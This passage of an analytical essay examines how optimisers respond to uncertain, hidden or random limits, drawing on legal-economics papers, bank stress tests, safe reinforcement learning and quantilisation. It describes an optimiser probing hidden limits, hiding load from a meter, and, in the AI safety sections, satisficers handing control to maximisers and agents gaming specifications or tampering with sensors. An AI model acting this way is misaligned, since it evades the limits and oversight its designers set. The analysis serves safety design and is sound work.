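The term [1 − F]L′ gives the firm a reason to do more. The firm pays for extra harm only if the court holds it liable, so with probability 1 − F the extra harm costs it nothing. The term F′L gives the firm a reason to do less, because extra load makes liability more likely, and a liable firm pays for all its harm, not just the harm from the extra load.

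If the limit is normally distributed around 10 with a standard deviation of 1, F is 0.5 and F′ is about 0.4 at a load of 10. The slope there is 5 − 19.9 = −14.9, so the firm over-complies and settles at about 9.0. With a standard deviation of 5, F′ is only 0.08 and the slope is about +1, so the firm under-complies and settles at about 10.3. Even with a standard deviation of 1, the firm would under-comply if the total harm at a load of 10 were less than about 12.5, because the slope would then be positive.

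Under incremental damages, a firm slightly over the limit pays almost nothing, so it has little reason to avoid being found liable. The slope at the best level is [1 − F]L′, which is never negative. The firm can therefore only under-comply, and in the example it runs at about 10.9.

Calfee and Craswell point out that this happens even when the court's errors are unbiased. In the example, the limit is too high as often as too low and averages 10, the ideal load, but the firm doesn't run at 10 under either damage rule.

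### Correcting the fine

A traditional recommendation is to divide the penalty by the probability of punishment. If a court holds the firm liable half the time, the penalty should double. Calfee and Craswell show that this works for incremental damages but makes full damages too high, since the firm may already be over-complying. They derive a different correction for each type of penalty, and the table applies each one to the firm, with a standard deviation of 1.

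| Penalty for exceeding the limit | Correction | Value in the example | Firm's actual load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental damages, multiplied | 1/F | 2 | 10 |
| Incremental damages plus an entry charge | (1 − F)L′/F′ | 12.5 | 10 |
| Full damages, multiplied | L′/(F·L′ + F′·L) | 0.40 | 14.3 |
| Fixed fine | L′/F′ | 25 | 20 |

The first two corrections work. The other two also make the slope zero at a load of 10, but that does not rule out the firm doing better at a much higher load. With full damages cut to 40 per cent, the firm would keep 140.0 at a load of 10 and 142.8 at 14.3. With a fixed fine of 25, it would keep 137.5 at 10 and 175 at 20. No fixed fine can bring the firm to 10 in this example, because the firm runs close to 20 if the fine is below about 71 and at about 8.7 or less if it is higher.

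The designer can instead move the average limit. With a fine of 200, raising it from 10 to about 12 moves the firm from 8.05 to 10. Calfee and Craswell prove that, under incremental damages, the optimiser moves in the same direction as the average limit but generally not as far. Under full damages, tightening the limit can backfire when the optimiser is already above the most likely limit and the distribution falls steeply there.

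Tightening an uncertain limit can also increase the load when the fine is fixed. If the fine is 100 and the average limit falls from 10 to 7, the firm raises its load from 8.4 to 20, because complying would now sacrifice too much profit. If the limit were known to be 7, the firm would run at 7 and earn 115.5, since running at 20 would leave it only 100 after the fine.

Two of the paper's other remedies avoid the problem of distant loads. One divides full damages by the probability of liability at the load the firm chooses, so the average payment always equals the harm. It requires courts to calculate that probability for every defendant, and it gives the worst offenders the smallest multiplier. The other uses incremental damages but also pays a firm below the limit for the harm it avoided, L(z) − L(x). Every firm would then have to come to court, even those that had complied. Both remedies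 work because they put a price on the load's harm, so the firm's best choice doesn't depend on where the limit is.

### When uncertainty harms the firm

The effect of uncertainty on an optimiser's payoff also depends on what is uncertain. Baker and Raskolnikov (2017), in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, separate uncertainty about the limit from uncertainty about detection and sanctions. They prove that greater uncertainty about the limit always lowers a risk-neutral firm's payoff if enforcement is targeted, so that larger violations are more likely to be punished, or if punishment is certain but the fine grows with the size of the violation.

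Suppose the firm pays a penalty of 20 for each unit by which it exceeds the limit. Under a known limit of 10, it runs at 10 and keeps 150. If the limit instead varies randomly around 10 with a standard deviation of 1, the firm still runs at 10, so it exceeds the limit half the time and pays an average penalty of 8. Raising the standard deviation to 2 doubles the average penalty to 16 but doesn't change the load. The penalty rises with uncertainty because the firm pays more when the limit turns out to be low but gains nothing when it turns out to be high.

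Uncertainty about the chance of detection has no such effect. If the chance of an inspection is 40 per cent in half of all years and 60 per cent in the rest, and the firm cannot tell which years are which, only the 50 per cent average matters to it. A firm can even gain from an uncertain limit if it needs advance approval from a cautious regulator, who approves only proposals well inside the limit. Greater uncertainty makes a very generous reading of the rule more likely, while a very harsh reading leaves the firm no worse off than an ordinary refusal would.

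As support, Baker and Raskolnikov cite a survey of 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions, in which three-quarters said they would accept higher taxes in return for clearer guidance on acceptable tax planning. The result fits their model, but it also fits a dislike of risk, and the respondents did not have to commit to paying more.

Raskolnikov (2017), in *Probabilistic Compliance*, objects to using the social optimum as the benchmark because, for many rules, such as those on corporate tax, nobody knows where it lies. He instead measures compliance by the probability that the authorities would find the behaviour lawful. In his simulations, which included a repetition of Calfee and Craswell's, greater certainty generally led to greater compliance by this measure. He acknowledges that simulations are not proof.

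The firm with a fine of 200 shows how both accounts can be true. As the standard deviation rises from 0.5 to 2, the firm cuts its load from 8.85 to 7.00, which looks like greater caution. But its chance of exceeding the limit rises from 1.1 to 6.7 per cent, which means less compliance in Raskolnikov's sense.

The right measure for a safety designer depends on where the randomness comes from. If the machine always breaks at 10 and only the inspector's line varies, the designer should look at the load. A standard deviation of 2 then leaves a gap of 3, and most of the fines are for loads that do no damage. If the machine's strength varies, every violation is a real overload, and the designer should look at the violation rate.

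Raskolnikov also expects compliance with a vague rule to weaken over time. Clients press their lawyers to approve cheaper and riskier positions, and the lawyers gradually read the rule as more forgiving. This resembles the drift Rasmussen described in organisations under cost pressure. A regulator can counter it by clarifying the rule or by repeating that the rule remains uncertain.

### Sorting optimisers by what they stand to gain

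A known limit treats everyone alike, although some users may gain far more than others from exceeding it. In *Legal Uncertainty as a Welfare Enhancing Screen*, Lang (2016) argues that a moderately uncertain limit can separate users who gain more from those who gain less. He considers a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to sign an exclusive contract with a dealer. European competition law exempts many such contracts if the firms' market shares are below 30 per cent, but firms find it hard to predict how the authorities will measure their share.

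Suppose one firm has a 25 per cent share and little to gain from a contract, and another has a 35 per cent share and a lot to gain. If both could predict the measurement exactly, the smaller firm would sign and the larger one would not. With measurement errors, the smaller firm risks a penalty and may decide not to sign, while the larger firm has some chance of escaping the penalty and may go ahead. Both changes benefit society if the smaller firm's contract would do more harm than good and the larger firm's would do the opposite.

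Lang proves that some uncertainty raises welfare if the regulator sets the threshold optimally and the uncertainty is not too large. In numerical examples, the best amount of uncertainty raised welfare by 30 to 305 per cent. Those examples assume that gains and errors are evenly spread, which suits the argument especially well. Lang does not recommend writing deliberately ambiguous laws.

*Differentiation Through Legal Uncertainty* (Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci, 2024) extends the idea to choices that vary by degree. In its model, the cost of taking precautions against accidents differs from person to person. Under a known standard, most people take exactly the required care, whatever it costs them. An uncertain standard gives them no exact point to aim for, so people with lower costs take more care.

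An uncertain limit likewise leads firms that gain different amounts from load to choose different loads. Suppose a second firm's earnings rise at the rate 14 − x, so it gains less from load than the original firm. With a fine of 200 and a known limit, both run at 10. If the limit instead has a standard deviation of 1, the original firm, which has more to gain, runs at 8.05 and the second at about 7.74.

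People can also disagree about where the limit is. Someone who finds precautions cheap may assume that others do too, and so expect courts to require a lot of care, while someone who finds them expensive will expect a lower standard. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci show that these beliefs can be rational when people know little about others, and that they move each person's behaviour in a socially useful direction.

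The amount of uncertainty still matters. In one of their numerical examples, total accident and precaution costs rose with a little uncertainty, fell almost to the lowest possible level with a moderate amount, and climbed above their starting point with more. The overall effect depends on how precaution costs vary across the population, so a designer who does not know this cannot tell whether uncertainty will help.

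These results are about distributing an activity well among users, and under them some people can exceed the average limit because their gains justify it. They give little support for using random limits when any excess could be disastrous, since the optimiser with the most to gain may then be the most dangerous.

### Risk, and violations that end the game

Besides the fine and the spread, the outcome depends on the optimiser's attitude to risk and on whether it can continue after a violation. Calfee and Craswell prove that risk aversion increases over-compliance under full damages, because a risk-averse defendant will give up more to avoid a possible large payment. Risk aversion also makes a firm more cautious under a fixed fine. Suppose the firm's utility from a profit of w is −e^(−w/100), so that the chance of a large loss counts for more than its average cost. A rare fine of 200 then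 affects the firm about as much as a fine of 639 would affect a risk-neutral firm, and it settles at about 7.6 instead of 8.05.

Sometimes a violation costs the optimiser its future. Suppose there is no fine, but exceeding the limit closes the firm for good. The limit is drawn afresh each period, and a firm that stays within it has a 90 per cent chance of operating for another period. If it always chooses load x, its total expected earnings are

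f(x) / (1 − 0.9(1 − F(x))).

With a standard deviation of 1, the best load is about 7.35. The firm exceeds the limit in only 0.4 per cent of periods, because closure would cost it about 1,040 in expected future earnings.

If the firm's earnings rise tenfold, the cost of closure does too, so the load stays at 7.35. Under a fixed fine of 200, the same increase would lead the firm to choose a load of 20. A designer who can credibly threaten permanent closure therefore does not need to know how much the optimiser earns, provided that future opportunities grow in proportion to present ones.

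The threat weakens when the optimiser has little to lose in later periods. If the chance of another period is 30 per cent instead of 90, the firm can expect to earn at most about 187 in total by being cautious. It does better to run at 20 in the first period, earn 200 and close.

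## Can an optimiser learn where a hidden or random limit lies?

An optimiser can find a fixed hidden limit by trial and error. If the designer redraws the hidden limit before every choice, the optimiser can learn only the distribution it is drawn from. If the designer shows each new limit, the optimiser has nothing to learn and follows the limit it is shown.

| The machine's limit | What the firm can learn | Where the firm settles |
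|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10, hidden | The limit, to within 0.01 | About 9.99 |
| Redrawn each period, hidden | The distribution only | 8.05 |
| Redrawn each period, shown | Every limit before it chooses | On each limit |

The second row uses the random limit from the previous section, which averages 10 with a standard deviation of 1 and carries a fine of 200.

### Searching for a fixed limit

Suppose the firm knows only that the limit lies between 8 and 12. It tries a load of 10. If nothing happens, the limit is between 10 and 12, and the firm tries 11 next. If it gets a fine, it tries 9. Each trial halves the interval, so after nine trials it is 4/2⁹ wide, or about 0.008. If the limit is equally likely to be anywhere in the range, about half the trials violate it.

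A firm can reduce violations by starting low and climbing, but it then needs more trials. The limit could lie in any of 400 intervals of width 0.01, and each must produce a different sequence of passes and violations for the firm to tell them apart. With t trials and at most two violations, there are 1 + t + t(t − 1)/2 possible sequences. This number first reaches 400 at t = 28, so the firm needs at least 28 trials.

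| Most violations the firm will accept | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 399 |
| 2 | 28 |
| 3 | 14 |
| 6 | 9 |

If the limit is 10, a firm that would otherwise stay at 8 gains about 22 per period by finding it. The plan with 28 trials costs at most 400 in fines, which the firm recovers within 19 periods at its new load. Keeping the limit secret therefore gives little lasting protection against an optimiser that can survive a few violations and expects to operate for a long time.

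A hidden limit works better if one violation closes the firm for good. Suppose that, if it avoids a violation, the firm has a 90 per cent chance of operating for another period. Moving from 8 to 8.1 would add about 12 to its total expected earnings, but it would bring a 2.5 per cent chance of losing about 1,150 in future earnings, an average loss of 29. The firm therefore stays at 8 and never learns where the limit is. However, the gap it leaves depends on where it believes the limit could be. If someone told it that the limit was between 9 and 11, it would run at 9 and earn 11.5 more per period.

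That gives the firm a reason to seek leaks. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, reject keeping decision rules secret as a practical defence, partly because some information is bound to leak over time. Firms with identical machines can also share their results, so that each firm commits only a few of the violations. People are often less thorough than this. The Czech drivers, for example, did not cluster their speeds below the secret speeding threshold.

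### Learning a limit that keeps changing

When the designer redraws the limit every period, a load that is safe today may break the limit tomorrow, but the firm can still collect statistics. If it sees each limit afterwards, it can estimate the average limit from 100 periods with a standard error of 0.1. If it sees only whether it broke the limit, it learns more slowly, especially about rare violations. At a load of 8, the true violation rate is 2.3 per cent, and after 1,000 periods the firm's estimate still has a standard error of about half a percentage point.

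An optimiser can close part of the gap by learning. A firm that wrongly believes the standard deviation is 2 starts at a load of 7.00, then moves up to 8.05 as it learns that the true figure is 1. The rest of the gap remains for as long as the designer keeps redrawing the limit and charging the fine.

The inspector has to redraw the limit frequently and unpredictably. If the limit changes only once every 100 periods, the firm can spend nine periods searching for it and the other 91 almost exactly on it. If the firm can predict the output of the inspector's random number generator, it knows every limit in advance.

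### A shared threshold that nobody can test

Some thresholds cannot be found by trial and error, because the first violation causes the disaster. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied this problem with groups of ten people who could each keep their money or contribute to a common effort. If the group's contributions fell short of a threshold, every member suffered a large loss. When the threshold was known to be 150, groups usually contributed enough. When it could be anywhere from 100 to 200, cooperation collapsed. Uncertainty about the size of the loss had no such effect.

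The same thing can happen to ten copies of the firm that share a total limit of 100, if exceeding it costs each of them 300. With a known limit, they can settle at 10 each, because one more unit would earn a firm 9.5 and cost it 300. If the limit could instead be anywhere from 50 to 150, each extra unit of load raises the chance of exceeding it by one percentage point. That costs the firm 3 on average, so a firm at 10 gains by adding more. All ten firms end up at 20, where they are certain to exceed the limit. Someone who owned all ten would count the full average loss of 30 per unit and stop at a total of 50.

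Uncertainty about a limit can therefore make a group reckless even when it would make a single optimiser cautious. In this example, the firms can still avoid the disaster if the range is narrower than about 26. Barrett and Dannenberg found a similar dividing line in *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014). Groups in their experiments often avoided the disaster when the range was narrow, but almost always caused it when the range was wide. The experiments were short games for modest stakes, so they are better evidence about the incentive than about how governments would behave.

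### Policies that see their budget

Varying a limit creates no margin if the optimiser can see the limit before it chooses. Suppose the firm's limit is 8, 10 or 12 with equal probability, and the designer shows it to the firm in advance. The firm runs exactly at the limit each time, so the gap is always zero. The pressure is 12, 10 or 8 respectively, which averages 10, the same as under a fixed limit.

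This is useful in safe reinforcement learning because a designer may want to change the cost budget without training a new policy. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains one policy that can adapt to budgets it was not trained on. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) learns from recorded data and takes the budget as an input. In its tests, actual cost was strongly correlated with the budget and stayed below it. A simpler policy that imitated the data and also took the budget as an input was less reliable. When the budget exceeded the highest cost in the data, this policy's cost rose sharply on one driving task, and its reward fell sharply on other tasks.

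Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, have the policy track its budget at every step. They estimate the lowest average future cost that could follow each action, and the policy may then choose only actions whose estimate fits within the remaining budget. During training they pair each recorded step with many budgets, so a single policy learns to handle all of them.

When an action's outcome is random, the method sets the next budget according to the state reached. Suppose the remaining budget is 10, and a costless action is equally likely to lead to a state where the lowest possible future cost is 2 or to one where it is 10. The average is 6, which leaves 4 to spare. Without discounting, the method adds this 4 to the lowest cost in each state, so the next budget is 6 in the first state and 14 in the second. These budgets still average 10, and Brahmanage and Kumar prove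 that the expected cost stays within the original budget, although an unlucky episode can exceed it. To prevent isolated unsafe actions as well, *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes turning the remaining budget into a cost limit for each action.

Brahmanage and Kumar compared five methods that accept different budgets on 38 simulated tasks. The table gives average cost as a multiple of the budget, so 1 means exactly on the limit. CDT is the Constrained Decision Transformer and BCRL is Brahmanage and Kumar's own method.

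| Method | SafetyGym (21 tasks) | BulletGym (8 tasks) | MetaDrive (9 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 1.06 | 1.04 | 0.80 |
| CAPS | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| CCAC | 3.18 | 1.07 | 0.07 |
| LSPC | 1.10 | 1.01 | 1.24 |
| BCRL | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

CDT's averages combine very different results, so they are weak evidence that it follows its budget closely. It spent 2.41 times the budget on one MetaDrive task and 1 per cent of it on HalfCheetah, where it still earned the highest reward of the five. CCAC's low cost on MetaDrive came with a reward slightly below zero. Each figure also averages over three budgets, so a policy that ignored the budget could score close to 1. A better test would plot cost against budget for each task, as the CDT study did for its own method.

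### Keeping the weights uncertain

A designer can also hide how much each part of an optimiser's performance will count. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, analyse this with an employer who wants a worker to put effort into both of two tasks. The worker finds one task harder, but the employer does not know which. Pay depends on performance, which is measured with some random error.

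If both tasks pay the same known rate, the worker puts all their effort into the easier one. The employer could correct this by paying more for the harder task if it knew which task the worker found harder. Offering a choice of two contracts does not solve the problem, because a worker who finds task 1 easier would pick the contract that pays extra for task 1, which the employer intended for someone who finds it harder. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of known linear contracts can get both types of worker to work on both tasks.

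Their alternative is to toss a coin after the worker has chosen how much effort to make. The coin decides which task pays β per unit and which pays kβ, where k is less than 1. Suppose β is 9, k is zero, and effort on the harder task costs 25 per cent more. The model predicts the following efforts, where r measures the worker's aversion to risk.

| Risk aversion r | Effort on easier task | Effort on harder task |
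|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.50 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 3.16 | 0.68 |
| 0.05 | 2.05 | 1.56 |
| 0.1 | 1.92 | 1.67 |

A worker who dislikes risk spreads their effort across the tasks as insurance, so that the coin affects their pay less. A risk-neutral worker considers only the average rate, which is 4.5 for each task, and does the easier one. This kind of opacity would therefore not lead a program that maximises its average score to balance its effort.

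The insurance makes pay riskier. A known contract paying 4 per unit on both tasks would produce the same total effort as the coin toss, counting each unit on the harder task as 1.25. But if measurement errors are independent, the cost of the pay risk from those errors is about 2.5 times as high under the coin toss. The coin itself adds more risk, and the employer has to raise basic pay to compensate for both.

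Ederer and colleagues prove that uncertain weights can beat every menu of known linear contracts if the employer values balance between the tasks enough and one of three conditions holds: the worker only slightly prefers one task, the worker is very risk-averse and measurement errors are small, or the errors are either small or highly correlated. Known contracts do better if the employer knows which task is easier, if the worker is not risk-averse enough, or if the employer's need for balance is weaker than the worker's preference between tasks. They also do better if the worker finds both tasks equally easy and the measurement errors are not perfectly correlated.

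The comparison covers only linear contracts. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that a more complicated known contract could give the worker the same incentives as the coin toss at lower cost to the employer. They prefer the coin toss because it is easier to describe and understand. This practical argument for opacity is weaker when the optimiser is software that can handle a complicated formula.

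Random pass marks are also useful only in narrow cases. *Incentivizing Agents through Ratings* (Xiao, 2026) models a school that wants students to invest in their skills but can only grade them, while employers pay according to the grade. For many common distributions of ability, a fixed minimum standard does as well as any random scheme. Randomness is necessary when low ability is most common and middling ability is scarce compared with both extremes, because it strengthens the incentives of weak and strong students while weakening those of students in between.

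### Random rules for judging people

Strategic classification studies decisions, such as loans and university admissions, in which applicants can spend resources to look better. In an example from Braverman and Garg, applicants have scores from 1 to 100 and are qualified at 50 or above. An applicant gains 1 from being accepted and loses 1/3 by raising their score by one point without becoming better qualified.

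If the university sets the pass mark at 50, unqualified applicants with 48 or 49 will raise their scores to 50. A pass mark of 52 sorts everyone correctly, since an applicant with 49 would have to spend 1 to reach it and would gain only 1 from admission. But qualified applicants with 50 and 51 have to spend 2/3 and 1/3 to reach the mark. With one applicant at each score, this wastes a total of 1.

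Now suppose the university accepts a score of 49 with probability 1/3, a score of 50 with probability 2/3, and anything higher with certainty. Each extra point adds at most 1/3 to the chance of acceptance, so nobody gains by spending effort to raise their score. The university makes 2/3 of a mistake on average. Braverman and Garg prove that, under some conditions on the cost of manipulation, the most efficient rule always makes it best for every applicant to leave their score alone.

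But the rule is unstable. Once applicants submit honest scores, the university can sort them perfectly with a pass mark of 50. If they expect this, they start manipulating again. A designer who announces a random limit therefore needs a way to commit to it.

*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) extends the theory to any number of features. The best random rule is never worse than the best fixed rule, because it can put all its probability on that fixed rule. The paper gives two conditions that together make the random rule strictly better: even the best fixed rule makes some errors, and there are two equally good fixed rules that applicants cannot game at the same time. Tossing a coin between those two rules then leaves applicants unable to respond ideally to both.

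The proof also assumes that the applicants' best response to a rule is the one that causes the most errors, which is not always true. In Braverman and Garg's example, the pass mark of 52 is accurate only because qualified applicants with scores of 50 and 51 raise them. The proof therefore supports the claim of strict improvement only where gaming makes decisions worse.

Hiding a fixed rule differs from randomising, and can be worse for the designer. Geary and Gouk cite work by Ghalme and colleagues in which applicants had to guess a hidden rule from past decisions. Under certain assumptions, secrecy made the rule's decisions considerably less accurate.

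Random rules also treat like cases differently. Two applicants with a score of 50 may get opposite answers, and Braverman and Garg note that the law may forbid this. When the penalty is money, the designer can avoid randomness by charging everyone the average fine, but a university cannot partly admit a student. Braverman and Garg suggest limiting the information that decision-makers receive, so that scores are noisier but the rule is fixed. In some of their examples, noise improved both accuracy and fairness between groups.

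Another objection to hiding a limit is that people who want to comply lose their guidance. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025) model applicants who can manipulate their score or improve, which is harder. A lender that announces its threshold and anticipates these choices sets a stricter threshold, which leads more applicants to improve. The paper illustrates this with data built from US credit score statistics. It does not compare the announced threshold with a hidden one, but the result depends on applicants knowing what score they need.

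### Secret models in bank stress tests

These objections all apply to the US Federal Reserve's stress tests. Each year the Fed estimates how much large banks would lose in a hypothetical recession, and uses the results to set part of their capital requirements. For years it kept many of the equations and variables in its models secret. Banks could still learn about them from the results, but slowly, because they received only one set a year and the scenario kept changing.

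In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams (2023) analyse what a regulator should reveal about the model it uses to stress-test banks. If banks know the model, they can game it by choosing assets whose risks it underestimates. If they don't, they may avoid socially useful investments for fear of failing, like a firm that stays at 8 when the limit is 10. The regulator can reduce this fear by making the test easier, but partial disclosure is still better in some cases, for example if capital shortfalls would not be very costly.

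The banking industry sued in December 2024. The plaintiffs argued that keeping the stress test models secret violated due process and that flaws in the models made capital requirements needlessly volatile, according to Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*. The Federal Reserve (2025) then invited public comment on its models and proposed a regular disclosure process. According to American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*, Governor Miran supported the plan because outside scrutiny would test the models more rigorously. In February 2026 the Fed froze banks' existing stress capital buffers until 2027 while it collected comments, according to Bloomberg's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026).

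The Fed's board approved the final rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, had said in a speech that the rules would end an "opaque and unnecessarily unpredictable framework" (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed's Bowman says changes to bank stress test coming soon*).

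TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* reports that the Fed will seek comments every year on its scenarios and on any material changes to its models. From 2028 it will average each bank's two latest results. It expects the changes to halve the yearly volatility of capital requirements without materially altering their total.

One of the new rules may limit gaming without keeping the shocks secret. The Fed will test banks with large trading businesses against two market shocks each year and count whichever causes the greater loss. A bank that protects itself against only one shock gains nothing more once the other causes the greater loss. Unlike a coin toss between the two shocks, the rule gives even a risk-neutral bank a reason to prepare for both. The rule doesn't protect against risks that neither shock includes.

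Governor Michael Barr, who opposed the final rules, said they would significantly weaken the test and leave it unable to judge whether the largest banks have enough capital. Nobody can check his prediction yet, because the new models first apply in 2027. It would gain support if banks then moved into assets that the published models treat as safe and those assets lost more than the models predict.

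## What would reduce the pressure itself?

Margins, barriers and random limits all leave the firm with something to gain from a looser limit. To remove that pressure, the designer has to move the optimiser's preferred point inside the limit.

### A price on every unit

Suppose the firm pays 12 for each unit of load, starting with the first. It now maximises 20x − x²/2 − 12x, whose slope is 8 − x, so it stops at 8. The limit of 10 is slack, so the pressure is zero. A fixed margin of 2 would put the firm at the same load but leave a pressure of 12.

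| Price per unit | Preferred load | Load under a limit of 10 | Gap | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 15 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 15 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

At a price of 12, the firm pays 96 and keeps 32 of the 128 it earns. The designer can return the 96 as a lump sum without changing the load, as long as the refund does not depend on what the firm does. The firm then loses 22 compared with running at 10, the same as under the margin.

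The price has to rise in proportion to earnings to keep the firm's preferred load at 8. If earnings are k times as large and the price stays at 12, the preferred load is 20 − 12/k. A 20 per cent rise in earnings is enough to move it from 8 to the limit of 10. With tenfold earnings it is 18.8, so the limit binds again, with a pressure of 88, and the designer would have to charge 120 to bring the firm back to 8. A tax on profits would grow with earnings automatically, but it would not move the preferred load. A firm that keeps 40 per cent of its profit still does best at 20, and its pressure at the limit falls only from 10 to 4.

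Pricing also gives the firm something new to influence. At a load of 8, a small price cut is worth 8 times the cut to the firm, and each unit of load it hides from the meter saves it 12. If the meter reads 10 per cent low, the effective price is 10.8 and the firm runs at a load of 9.2.

### Capping the reward

A designer can instead cap the reward at a load inside the limit. If load beyond 7 earns nothing extra, every load from 7 upwards earns 115.5, and the firm gains nothing from a looser limit. A designer who trains a policy can write this cap into the reward. For an independent firm, the cap would amount to a 100 per cent tax on earnings above 115.5.

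The cap leaves the firm indifferent between 7 and 10, so it does not guarantee a gap. A charge of 0.01 per unit is enough to make the firm prefer 7.

Uncertainty again gives the firm a reason to go further. Suppose the reward depends on the actual load, which varies around the firm's target with a standard deviation of 0.5. A firm that aims for 7 falls short half the time and loses 2.7 on average. Aiming for 8 cuts this loss to about 0.06, and aiming for 9 cuts it to less than 0.0001. Each increase in the target makes the full reward slightly more likely, so a firm that maximises its average reward raises its target all the way to 10. Yudkowsky's cauldron-filling agent keeps pouring for the same reason.

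But the gain from extra certainty is small, and a modest penalty can outweigh it. The next table compares a penalty of 12 alone with a cap at 7 combined with a penalty of 1, as the reward grows and the penalties stay fixed.

| Reward multiplied by | Target, price of 12 | Pressure, price of 12 | Target, cap and price of 1 | Pressure, cap and price of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 7.7 | 0 |
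| 2 | 10 | 8 | 7.9 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 88 | 8.2 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | 988 | 8.6 | 0 |

With the cap, a hundredfold increase in the incentive moves the target by less than 1, because the chance of falling short shrinks quickly as the target rises. This depends on the error being normally distributed. If the load sometimes dropped by 5 without warning, the firm would have a much stronger reason to aim high.

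### Satisficing

A satisficer accepts any option that is good enough. In *Satisficing and Maximizing*, the philosopher Michael Byron traces the idea to the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that the standard rules of rational choice require calculations no human can do. Simon used the idea to explain how people with limited powers make decisions, and AI safety researchers took it up as a way to make a powerful optimiser stop once it finds a good enough option.

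Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, describes an agent that values each paperclip equally and has a target of nine. It can stop once it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten, because the expected number is then nine. An agent that maximises a capped reward might keep counting its paperclips to be surer that it has enough. The objection about certainty therefore applies to capped maximisers but not to an agent whose threshold is an expected value. With the reward capped at 7 and a threshold of 112, the firm can aim for 7, where it averages 112.8, and need not aim higher.

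A satisficer has no reason to avoid 10 either. Every target from 7 to 10 passes the threshold, and the definition does not determine which one it picks. A firm that raises its load from zero and stops at the first acceptable value ends at 7, while one that starts from an existing plan to run at 10 keeps that plan.

*New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, discusses a more serious version of this problem. A satisficer might build or hire a maximiser, because maximising is a very effective way to get a result that is good enough. If the firm hands its controls to a contractor paid by output, the contractor runs the machine at 10, regardless of the firm's own modest target. Satisficing permits this choice, but how likely it is depends on how the agent searches, which a threshold alone does not determine.

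### Drawing from a trusted distribution

The MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation, a rule for choosing among good options. The designer supplies a distribution of actions they trust, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely each one is. The agent ranks these actions by score and draws one at random from the top fraction q. When q is 1, the agent imitates the distribution, and as q approaches zero, its choice approaches the highest-scoring action in the distribution.

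Taylor's main result limits the harm from anything the score leaves out:

1. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution, and c(a) the harm it does, which is never negative.
2. The quantiliser discards everything outside the top fraction q and scales up the rest so that the probabilities again add to 1. It therefore chooses any action with probability at most D(a)/q.
3. Its expected harm is the sum of each action's probability times its harm, which is at most 1/q times the same sum for D.

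At q = 0.1 the expected harm is at most ten times that of the trusted distribution, and at q = 0.01 it is at most a hundred times. These limits hold even if the designer does not know what the harm is. MIRI adds that quantilisation is optimal among strategies whose expected harm is limited in this way.

The bound does not keep the firm away from its limit. If the trusted distribution is uniform between 0 and 10 and q is 0.1, the quantiliser always draws a load between 9 and 10. If the true limit is 9.5, a load from the trusted distribution exceeds it 5 per cent of the time and the quantiliser's load exceeds it 50 per cent of the time, the full tenfold increase that the bound allows.

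A more cautious distribution of loads gives a better result. In the next table, no limit is enforced, and experienced operators choose loads that are normally distributed with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1.

| q | Average load | Average earnings | Chance of exceeding 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 115.0 | 0.135% |
| 0.5 | 7.8 | 125.4 | 0.27% |
| 0.1 | 8.8 | 136.7 | 1.35% |
| 0.01 | 9.7 | 146.5 | 13.5% |
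| 0.001 | 10.4 | 153.6 | 100% |

Multiplying the earnings by ten changes none of these loads, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. Loosening the limit doesn't change the quantiliser's draws either, as long as the trusted distribution stays the same. If the designer instead defines that distribution as uniform over all permitted loads, raising the limit to 11 moves the draws to between 9.9 and 11.

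The trusted distribution also limits how often a quantiliser gains room indirectly. If operators tamper with the load sensor in one decision in a thousand, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 does so in at most one in a hundred. MIRI applies the same reasoning to delegation: a quantiliser is unlikely to hand over to a maximiser if doing so is very improbable under the trusted distribution.

MIRI also reports that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. The guarantee can weaken, for example, because the factor of 1/q applies separately to each draw. Suppose damage requires three periods in a row above 9, which happens once in a thousand sequences under the uniform distribution. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 that draws separately each period is above 9 every time, so damage becomes a thousand times as likely. Drawing a complete three-period plan from the best tenth would restore the tenfold bound,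 but the designer would then need a trusted distribution over whole plans.

### When the guarantee fails

The proof also requires that harm is never negative, so that hidden benefits cannot cancel it out in the average. Suppose 90 per cent of the trusted actions have a hidden benefit of 1 and the other 10 per cent do hidden harm of 9. The average harm is zero, so the distribution looks harmless. If the harmful actions also have the highest scores, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 always picks one of them and does harm of 9.

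Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, extends the bound to such cases. Let k be the greatest average hidden harm that the trusted distribution may have, and c the greatest hidden benefit of any action. The quantiliser's true performance is then at least its average score minus

k/q + c(1 − q)/q.

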